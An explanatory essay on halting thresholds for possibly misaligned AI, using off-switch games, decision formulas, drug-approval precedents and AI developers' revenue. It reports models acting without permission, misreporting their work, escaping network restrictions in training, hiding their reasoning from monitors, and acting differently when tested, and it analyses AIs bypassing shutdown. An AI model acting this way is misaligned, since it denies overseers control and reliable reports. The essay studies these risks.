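# Does a more useful AI push its developers to accept more risk of missing misalignment?

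## What are the two ways to get a decision to halt an AI wrong?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. A developer who suspects this can halt the system by stopping all or part of its training, deployment or use. Existing tests give only uncertain evidence about a system's aims, so the developer may halt an aligned system or keep running a misaligned one. Halting a more useful system means losing more valuable work, which may affect how strongly a developer must suspect misalignment before acting.

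OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out longer jobs with less human help inside ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests showed that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less apt to give up when a task got hard. But it also sometimes carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools where that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The improvement and the problems may be hard to separate, since a model that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through the ones its users put there on purpose. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding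 safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

Was that the right call? If the overreach was a habit that ordinary monitoring would have contained, OpenAI gave up a better product for little. If it was a sign of something worse, a release would have spread the problem to everyone who used the model. Leaving aside that alignment comes in degrees, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The overseer halts the system | The overseer leaves it running |
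|---|---|---|
| **The system is misaligned** | Correct halt (true positive) | False negative, or miss |
| **The system is aligned** | False positive, or false alarm | Correct clearance (true negative) |

"Positive" here means a finding of misalignment, as a positive result in medicine means a finding of disease. The literature does not always use this convention. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026), which scores automated checks on single outputs rather than whole systems, labels an aligned output 1 and a misaligned one 0. It reports "coverage", the share of misaligned outputs that at least one check flags, and a "false failure rate", the share of aligned outputs that the checks wrongly flag. Because one flag from any check counts, adding a check can never lower either rate, and catching more misaligned outputs this way tends to mean stopping more aligned ones.

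A miss occurs when developers fail to align a system and don't realise it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes two ways that using AI agents for alignment research can fail: the developers find no solution and know it, or they find a flawed one and wrongly believe that it works. They can still halt in the first case, but in the second they see no reason to. The other error is a false alarm, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) penalises explicitly. The auditor in its model earns a reward for catching misbehaviour and incurs a penalty for each false positive and for the audit itself. Without the penalty for false positives, an auditor would have little reason not to flag anything doubtful.

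### Prior, evidence and threshold

Before seeing the test result, the overseer assigns a probability that the system is misaligned, called the prior. It might be based on experience with earlier models or knowledge of how the developer trained this one. The overseer then raises or lowers this probability based on the test result, and halts the system if the updated probability is above the halting threshold. A higher threshold is laxer because the overseer needs to be more suspicious before halting.

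In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI systems with a 5% prior probability of misalignment, 50 are misaligned. A test flags 80% of the misaligned systems and 10% of the aligned ones, giving 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. A flagged system therefore has about a 30% chance of being misaligned, and an unflagged one about a 1% chance. An overseer with a threshold of 20% halts every flagged system, resulting in 95 false alarms and 10 misses. An overseer with a threshold of 50% halts none, resulting in no false alarms and 50 misses. Both overseers interpret the same test correctly. Changing the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other, so reducing both at once requires a better test.

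Real tests are less clear-cut than this one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in which one AI model sets up situations that tempt another to weaken a human control over it. The auditor runs 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios, 320 per model, and a judge model grades each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of valid audits that score 7 or more, the level at which the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. This cut-off is itself a small halting threshold, since an audit graded 6 is not counted as a clear violation. The report presents the result as a measure of propensity in constructed scenarios, so an overseer still has to estimate the probability that the system is misaligned in use.

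Tests can also mislead because a model may detect that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, tried GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in simulated cybersecurity work without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour. A model might break rules more freely if it expects no real harm, or follow them more carefully if it thinks it is being tested. The Beam audits try to deal with this by dropping any run that the judge rates as evaluation-aware, but the judge has to work from what a model writes and would miss any awareness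 the model doesn't express.

### Degrees of halting

Halting is usually partial. A developer can disable one feature, such as a model's access to outside tools, and leave the rest running. Cancelling a release goes further but can still save most of the investment. For example, OpenAI will keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

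Stopping a training run is a more drastic step. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that training resumed on 1 October.

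Pacing, which means developing more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up, is similar to halting but not quite the same. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when no particular system was under suspicion. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

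The degree of a halt matters because a false alarm does less harm when the halt is small. An overseer can sensibly cut off a model's internet access on a suspicion too weak to justify scrapping the model. A single developer may therefore have a separate threshold for each step it could take.

### The off-switch game

All this assumes the overseer can halt the system. But almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would have reason to leave its off switch working.

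Their game has two players, a human and a robot, and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth some amount $U$ to the human, which may be positive or negative. The human knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its sole goal is to make the human's payoff as large as possible. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of $U$.
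2. It switches itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or presses the switch, for 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once yields 4 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If it waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting wins, and the reason is general:

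$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting for a rational human, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The inequality is strict whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. So a robot that is unsure what the human wants gains by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the human's choice.

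The result weakens once the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Suppose the human in the example above chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now yields 6.8, still well ahead of the 4 from acting at once. But if only the value of the good outcome changes, from 10 to 60, acting at once yields 44 and waiting yields 42.8. The robot now serves the human better by ignoring the switch, because each wrongful shutdown loses 60 instead of 10. This overstates the effect somewhat, since the human in the paper errs mostly when little is at stake, whereas this example holds the error rate fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that even with a faultless human, the robot's incentive to keep the switch shrinks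 as the expected value of the action grows, though it never turns negative.

### When the AI knows things the human does not

The human in that game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

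Their main example concerns deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code pays as follows, and not running it pays 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
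|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and presses the switch. A human on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and lets the code run. The average payoff is 1. A better plan has the AI run legacy code without waiting and wait only when the code is modern. The AI then bypasses the human half the time, but the average payoff rises to 7/4.

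In the always-waiting version, the human already makes both kinds of mistake, though about a single action rather than a whole system. On version 1.0, she stops legacy code that would have been worth +3, and on version 2.0, she lets through legacy code worth −1. In both cases she reasons correctly but lacks a fact.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer, at no loss, to a human who knows everything the AI knows. When the human knows less than that, giving them more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the human the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI waits less often under the plan that achieves this payoff.

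### An overseer who is also unsure of the AI's aims

Both games give the robot the human's own payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that there is no "inherent" misalignment between their two players; trouble arises only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. Garber and colleagues also keep the shared payoff, but credit Carey with relaxing it in 2018. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts from the same principle, with a robot whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. This is a reasonable way to study what a well-meant design would do, but it leaves out whether the system has those aims at all, which is what a real overseer most wants to know.

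Without that assumption, the system's behaviour at the switch is much harder to interpret. A misaligned system might also wait for approval, if waiting kept the overseer's trust, and it might describe its proposal misleadingly. Something like this may already happen. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Bypassing the switch is also ambiguous, since the AI in the file-deletion game shares the human's aims exactly and still goes around her half the time. An overseer who didn't know about the shared aims could easily take this for misalignment and shut down a system that was helping her. The shelved Astra model's habit of carrying on without permission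 could likewise be a sign of misalignment or an attempt to help, and there is no table of payoffs outside the game to settle which.

Even a perfectly rational overseer can switch off an aligned system or leave a misaligned one on. The more useful an aligned system would be, the more she loses by switching it off, and she may lose even more if rivals keep going. As this loss grows, developers may demand stronger evidence of misalignment before they halt a system, and so let more misaligned systems run.

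## How much misalignment risk is worth accepting as a system becomes more useful?

Running an aligned system produces a benefit, $B$, beyond what the next-best available system would have produced. Running a misaligned one causes a loss, $L$. Halting produces neither, so its value is 0. If $p$ is the probability that the system is misaligned, given everything the overseer knows, then running the system is worth, on average,

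$$(1-p)B - pL$$

The overseer should halt when this is negative, which happens when $pL$ is larger than $(1-p)B$. Rearranging gives the halting threshold:

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose $L$ is 99. If $B$ is 1, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If $B$ rises to 10, the threshold is 10/109, or about 9%. An overseer who thinks there is a 5% chance of misalignment should therefore halt the less useful system and run the more useful one. As long as $L$ is much larger than $B$, the threshold is roughly $B/L$, so making a system ten times as useful raises the acceptable probability of misalignment almost tenfold.

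The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of loss to gain that would justify a given threshold. An overseer who halts a system only when the probability of misalignment is above 20% is acting as if the loss from a misaligned system would be four times the gain from an aligned one. With a threshold of 50%, she is acting as if the loss would be no bigger than the gain, which would be hard to defend for a system that could do serious damage.

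Doctors have used the same rule for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near-certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is from treating someone who has the disease and the harm is from treating someone who doesn't. If halting is the treatment and misalignment is the disease, the benefit is $L$, the harm is $B$, and the two formulas are the same.

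### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more, or less, than those of the disease. An overseer could weight $L$ in the same way. If $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 99, counting each unit of loss five times lowers her threshold from 9% to 2%. Two developers who agree on every fact about a system could therefore disagree about halting it if they weight losses differently.

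The overseer's definition of misalignment also matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic formula fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that treatment should prevent, because the outcome then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. An overseer would make this mistake if she called a system misaligned only when it did serious damage. Defining misalignment by a system's aims avoids the double counting, but $L$ must then be an average over all misaligned systems, including those whose unwanted aims would do little harm.

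Nobody knows $L$ precisely, so a developer could check whether its decision to run a system holds across the plausible range of values. If small changes in $L$ change the decision, the developer should have little confidence in it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) takes a similar approach to allocating donated kidneys. It weights a false positive at 1 and a false negative at $\beta$, which gives a threshold of $1/(1+\beta)$, and evaluates policies at seven values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 9, corresponding to thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

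### Deciding from an imperfect test

The overseer can't observe $p$ directly and has to estimate it from a test. Suppose aligned systems score 0 on average and misaligned ones score 2. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of systems score within one point of their group's average. The two groups overlap, so a score of 1.5 could come from an aligned system that scored unusually high or from a fairly typical misaligned one.

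The likelihood ratio is how often misaligned systems get a given score divided by how often aligned ones do. It determines how much the score should change the overseer's belief that a system is misaligned. For these two bell curves, the ratio at a score of $x$ is $e^{2x-2}$. At a score of 1, halfway between the groups, the ratio is 1, so the score is no evidence either way. The ratio is about 2.7 at a score of 1.5 and about 7.4 at a score of 2.

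The overseer then multiplies the prior odds of misalignment by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. Suppose the prior is 2%. There are then 2 misaligned systems for every 98 aligned ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. A system that scores 1.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so its updated odds are about 2.7 to 49, which is about a 5% probability of misalignment.

In odds, the halting threshold is simply $B/L$. The overseer should therefore halt when the likelihood ratio times 0.02/0.98 is more than $B/L$, or equivalently when

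$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{0.98\,B}{0.02\,L}$$

If $B$ is 1 and $L$ is 100, the right side is 0.49. The likelihood ratio passes 0.49 at a score of 0.64, so the overseer halts every system that scores above 0.64. The bell curve for misaligned systems has 8.7% of its area below that score, and these are the misses. The curve for aligned systems has 26% of its area above it, and these are the false alarms. The table compares this baseline with two more capable systems:

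| System | $B$ | $L$ | Halting threshold | Halt if score is above | Misses (share of misaligned systems) | False alarms (share of aligned systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.64 | 8.7% | 26% |
| More useful | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 1.79 | 42% | 3.6% |
| More useful and more dangerous | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | −0.51 | 0.6% | 69% |

When only the benefit rises, the overseer goes from missing about one misaligned system in eleven to missing more than two in five. The laxer cut-off is still better. Suppose she reviews 1,000 systems, of which 20 are misaligned. If she kept the baseline cut-off of 0.64 after $B$ had risen to 10, the total loss from her misses and false alarms would be about 2,700, compared with about 1,200 under the laxer cut-off.

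The rise in $B$ also shifts the burden of proof from those who want to run the system to those who want to halt it, because it changes what the overseer does without a test. At baseline, the 2% prior is above the 1% threshold, so she would halt an untested system and needs a reassuring score before she runs it. For the more useful system, the prior is well below the threshold, so she would run it untested and needs an alarming score before she halts it.

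In the last row, the loss has grown a hundredfold, and the overseer halts even systems that score slightly below the average for aligned ones. She catches nearly every misaligned system but also halts more than two-thirds of the aligned ones. The test is now barely worth having. Halting all 1,000 systems without testing them would forgo 9,800 in benefits, and the best use of the test reduces the total loss only to about 8,000, though a better test could reduce it much further.

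### When both the benefit and the loss grow

More capable systems can probably do both more good and more harm, so $B$ and $L$ are likely to rise together. Suppose each grows as a power of capability, $c$, with $B = b\,c^{m}$ and $L = \ell\,c^{n}$, where $b$ and $\ell$ are constants. The threshold is then

$$\frac{B}{B+L} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\ell}{b}\,c^{\,n-m}}$$

As $c$ increases, the threshold rises only if $m$ is larger than $n$. It stays the same if the two exponents are equal and gets stricter if $n$ is larger. In the table, a tenfold rise in capability turns the baseline into the more useful system if $m$ is 1 and $n$ is 0, and into the more dangerous one if $m$ is 1 and $n$ is 2.

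The way we measure capability doesn't matter much. Replacing $c$ with its square root, for example, would double both exponents and leave the larger one larger. The result doesn't really depend on powers either, since the general condition is that $B$ must grow by a larger percentage than $L$. But either quantity could stop growing. If a misaligned system could already cause the worst possible disaster, greater capability could raise $L$ only by making that disaster more likely or making lesser disasters worse, while $B$ might keep growing.

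The fact that AI systems are becoming more useful doesn't settle whether developers should accept a higher probability of misalignment. The answer depends on whether benefits are growing proportionally faster than potential losses, which would favor accepting more risk, or more slowly, which would favor becoming stricter.

If "risk" means expected loss rather than the probability of misalignment, though, a more useful system always justifies accepting more of it. At the threshold, the expected loss $pL$ equals the expected benefit $(1-p)B$, which is close to $B$ when $p$ is small. The largest expected loss worth accepting is about 1 at baseline and between 9 and 10 for both of the more capable systems. An overseer of the dangerous system should tolerate only a tenth of the baseline probability of misalignment, yet the expected loss she accepts is about ten times as large. People who disagree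 about whether developers are "taking more risk" may be using the word differently, some for the probability and others for the expected loss.

### Why a developer's cut-off might move

A developer that starts running systems it would once have halted may simply be responding to a real change in $B/L$, as in the shift from the baseline to the more useful system. If $L$ really has stayed the same, the benefits lost by keeping the old cut-off would outweigh the harm avoided.

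But the developer may have counted the rise in $B$ and neglected the rise in $L$. This mistake is easy to make because the developer can see benefits in sales and usage, but has to guess the loss from a misaligned system, since such a loss may never have happened. Suppose the developer is running the more dangerous system but still thinks $L$ is 100. It will halt only above a score of 1.79 and miss 42% of misaligned systems, each of which now causes a loss of 10,000. Over 1,000 systems, its errors cause losses of about 84,000, compared with 8,000 if it had used the right value of $L$. The developer may not notice the mistake, because the reasoning is the same as in the justified case and only one input is wrong.

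One defence is to fix the acceptable level of risk in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this could prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. It also concedes that risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate and that thresholds may give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. It therefore recommends that thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Another drawback is that a fixed threshold rules out justified changes to the acceptable level of risk as well as unjustified ones.

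A developer that can't move the threshold can still lower its estimate of the probability of misalignment. Suppose $B$ and $L$ keep their baseline values of 1 and 100, but the developer now believes that only 0.2% of its systems are misaligned, rather than 2%. The threshold is still 1%, but the developer needs stronger evidence to reach it. It will halt only above a score of 1.80, almost exactly the cut-off for the more useful system, and will miss the same 42% of misaligned systems.

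If the new prior is accurate, this is fine. Only 2 in every 1,000 systems are misaligned instead of 20, so missing 42% of them means missing fewer than one. If the prior is wishful thinking and the real figure is still 2%, the developer misses more than eight per 1,000, and the total loss from its errors is about twice what it needs to be. An outsider who sees only the cut-off can't tell whether the developer has become more tolerant of misalignment or more confident that its systems are aligned. To find out, she would need the developer's prior and its separate estimates of $B$ and $L$. If the prior had changed, she would also want evidence for the change that was unrelated to how much money the system could make, such as a better training method.

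### Waiting for more evidence

So far we have assumed that the overseer must make a final decision immediately, but an overseer can often pause a system, investigate and decide later. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original threshold model is for cases where no further test is available.

Suppose the more useful system, with $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, has a 5% probability of misalignment. This is below the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer should run it if the only alternative is to scrap it. Running it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Now suppose a short pause would reduce the benefit by 5% and reveal for certain whether the system is aligned. She would then run an aligned system for 9.5 and halt a misaligned one for 0. Pausing is therefore worth 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9, twice as much as running the system immediately. Replacing 10 in the threshold formula with 0.5, the benefit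 lost by pausing, gives a threshold of 0.5% for the pause, far stricter than the one for scrapping the system. Real investigations rarely give a certain answer, so the true threshold would be somewhere between 0.5% and 9.1%, but even quite weak suspicion can justify pausing a very useful system if the pause is short and informative.

Some evidence comes only from running the system. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a new technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm can't reverse scaling up, so a harmful technology may already be widespread by the time the firm finds out. Waiting avoids this but delays the gains if the technology is good. A firm that scales up less now keeps the option to stop later at a lower level, and a one-off comparison of $B$ and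 $L$ leaves out the value of that option.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a firm is learning, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm can scale the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The result suggests that when scaling up is hard to undo, an overseer should control how quickly a system's use expands, not just whether it runs. It doesn't establish how fast is too fast for any actual AI system, since that depends on the same unknown benefits and harms.

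### A precedent from drug approval

Drug regulators also have to choose between acting on uncertain evidence and holding back something useful. In a clinical trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* explains that regulators call a wrong approval a Type I error, or false positive. The labels are reversed for AI, where approving a misaligned system is a miss, or false negative, and rejecting an aligned one is a false alarm, or false positive.

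*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the rate of wrong approvals that would minimise the total expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, that rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the conventional rate.

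An earlier working-paper version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), with the same title, sets out the calculation in detail. The harm from wrongly rejecting a good drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they measure on a scale from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, cirrhosis of the liver 0.49 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm from wrongly approving a bad drug comes from its side effects, which they set at 0.07 per patient. Rejecting a good drug is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving a bad one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less harmful for prostate cancer. They assume a 50% prior probability that the drug works, and choose the pass mark and the size of the trial together to minimise expected harm. For a trial of a given size, the pass mark follows the same likelihood-ratio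 rule as the AI test.

The severity measure accounts for existing treatments, which is partly why prostate cancer scores so low. Similarly, $B$ is only what a system adds beyond the next-best one, so even a large and impressive system may have a small $B$ if a safer one does nearly as well.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also recommend smaller trials for deadlier diseases, with 1,027 patients in each arm for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. Every extra patient delays an effective drug, and delay does more harm when the disease is worse. If this carries over to AI, usefulness may push developers to test less as well as to demand stronger evidence before they halt.

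The prior also matters a great deal. If regulators think a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the share of ineffective drugs they should approve rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, even though the harm from each kind of mistake stays the same. An AI developer's prior is usually much less certain than this, so its best cut-off will be uncertain too.

The precedent only partly supports accepting more misses as AI becomes more useful. For simplicity, Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same value, 0.07, for the harm of side effects in every disease. This in effect lets $B$ vary while holding $L$ fixed, as in the move from the baseline to the more useful system, and guarantees that the threshold loosens. If drugs for deadlier diseases also had proportionally worse side effects, their result would largely disappear. Their method applies to AI, but their conclusion applies only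 if the harm from a misaligned system grows more slowly than the benefit from an aligned one.

Regulators have been cautious about taking up such ideas. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's 2026 draft guidance allows some trials to depart from a fixed rate of wrong approvals, but only in specific contexts and with the agency's agreement. The company running the trial must also justify the design across a comprehensive set of scenarios. Companies can therefore argue for a different error rate, but the guidance does not set a general rule that more valuable drugs face an easier test.

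Drug trials also produce better evidence than AI tests do. Researchers give the drug to real patients and compare them with a control group, so they can observe many harms directly, although they may miss slow or rare side effects. An AI system might detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do, and the worst harms from AI may be of a kind no one has observed. An overseer is therefore much less sure of both $p$ and $L$ than a drug regulator is of the equivalent quantities.

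The other big difference is who bears the risk. The patient who takes a new drug stands to gain or lose the most from it. Patients with a serious illness and no good treatment may reasonably accept more uncertainty in exchange for earlier access, as *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* notes for medical devices. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives could estimate how harmful each kind of error is, while the FDA makes the final decision. A misaligned AI system could harm people who never used it and had no say in whether to run it. Customers' willingness to take a risk doesn't justify it when much of the risk falls on other people, and a developer that leaves those people's losses out of $L$ will set its threshold too high.

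## What does halting an aligned system cost, and is the cost rising?

Some people think AI is already too valuable to halt. The economist Joshua Gans starts from the premise that "We are not slowing down AI development because its economic value is too high." He was writing after a conference where another economist, Chad Jones, argued that society should probably spend about 5% of GDP on reducing the risk that superintelligent AI kills everyone. Gans points out that the only currently known way to reduce that risk is to slow AI progress dramatically, which isn't happening.

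A superintelligent AI might kill people because it feared they would shut it down. Gans argues that it would have nothing to fear, because people have no reason to threaten something so valuable. The same premise implies that people would leave a valuable AI running even if it were misaligned.

High value may explain why nobody slows down, but developers would behave the same way if they thought misalignment was unlikely or ignored losses that fall on other people. Gans also discusses AI development as a whole, while an overseer usually has to decide about one system.

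Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has a similar worry about single systems. In a podcast interview, Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, he discusses why we shouldn't feel confident that seeing an AI try to escape would persuade a developer to stop using it. Under the threshold formula, even a developer who reasons correctly could keep using the system. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 2%, and a misaligned system is ten times as likely as an aligned one to do something that looks like an escape attempt. Seeing the system do this raises the probability of misalignment to about 17%. If $L$ is 100, the developer halts when $B$ is 10, because the threshold is 9%, but carries on when $B$ is 30, because the threshold is 23%.

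This example holds $L$ fixed, which favors the developer. A system that tries to escape is probably one of the more dangerous kinds of misaligned system, so the attempt should also raise the estimate of $L$. But if $B$ is large enough, even alarming evidence won't justify a halt. $B$ is the loss from halting an aligned system, which could include lost sales for the developer, lost output for its customers and delays to the developer's own research.

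### Lost sales

The best sales figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in late 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes an amended filing with the US financial regulator that lists revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the whole first half of 2025.

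OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. Dividing each company's revenue by the number of days in the period gives a rough cost per day:

| Company and period | Revenue | Revenue per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | $6 million |
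| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $127 million |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $184 million |
| OpenAI, April–June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | about $74 million |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | about $109 million |

These amounts are an upper bound on the sales a developer would lose during each day of a halt. They assume the developer switches off everything it sells and no customer makes up the missed work later. Halting one model would cost less, because many customers would use another model from the same company. The amounts don't include later sales lost because customers leave permanently for a rival.

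Developers more often quote annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion into about $5.4 billion a month. That is $178 million a day, close to the figure from the quarterly accounts. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

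OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal attributes these numbers to unnamed people in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a busy few weeks can inflate it. Blake (2026) writes in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that an earlier figure of about $70 billion came down to $50 billion partly because of different accounting.

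Different accounting methods also make the two companies' revenues hard to compare. Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its headline figures relative to companies that report net revenue. Gross accounting counts the whole price a customer pays through a reseller, while net accounting leaves out the reseller's share. Each company's revenue growth is therefore more informative than the gap between their revenues.

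### Could a developer afford to halt?

If an AI developer halted its system, most of the lost revenue would come out of profit. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) explains that a developer's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the computing power (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

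Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards, before approving a launch, ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. The model would cover continuing computing bills, remaining obligations to customers, and the effects on cash and pay.

The published figures allow a crude version of this test. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on operating costs of about $17.5 billion. If it had sold nothing and still paid those costs, it would have used about 13% of the $132 billion in cash and investments it held at the end of June. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which implies costs of about $21 billion. Those costs are about a sixth of the $130 billion or more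 that OpenAI says it had on its balance sheet.

Both companies could therefore pay for a complete 90-day shutdown, and a delay to a single release would cost far less. Customers and lenders might still lose confidence, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that just five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But a developer with this much cash can't easily claim that a pause would bankrupt it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

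An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of what happens to sales when a developer's best models become unavailable. The US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all customers. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* dates the order to 12 June and describes the two models as Anthropic's most powerful.

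Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. This is only weak evidence that the suspension cost Anthropic little, because the models were available for most of the quarter and nobody knows what sales would have been otherwise. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes this mainly to customers' complaints about several Claude models and to stronger competition from OpenAI.

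### Customers' lost output

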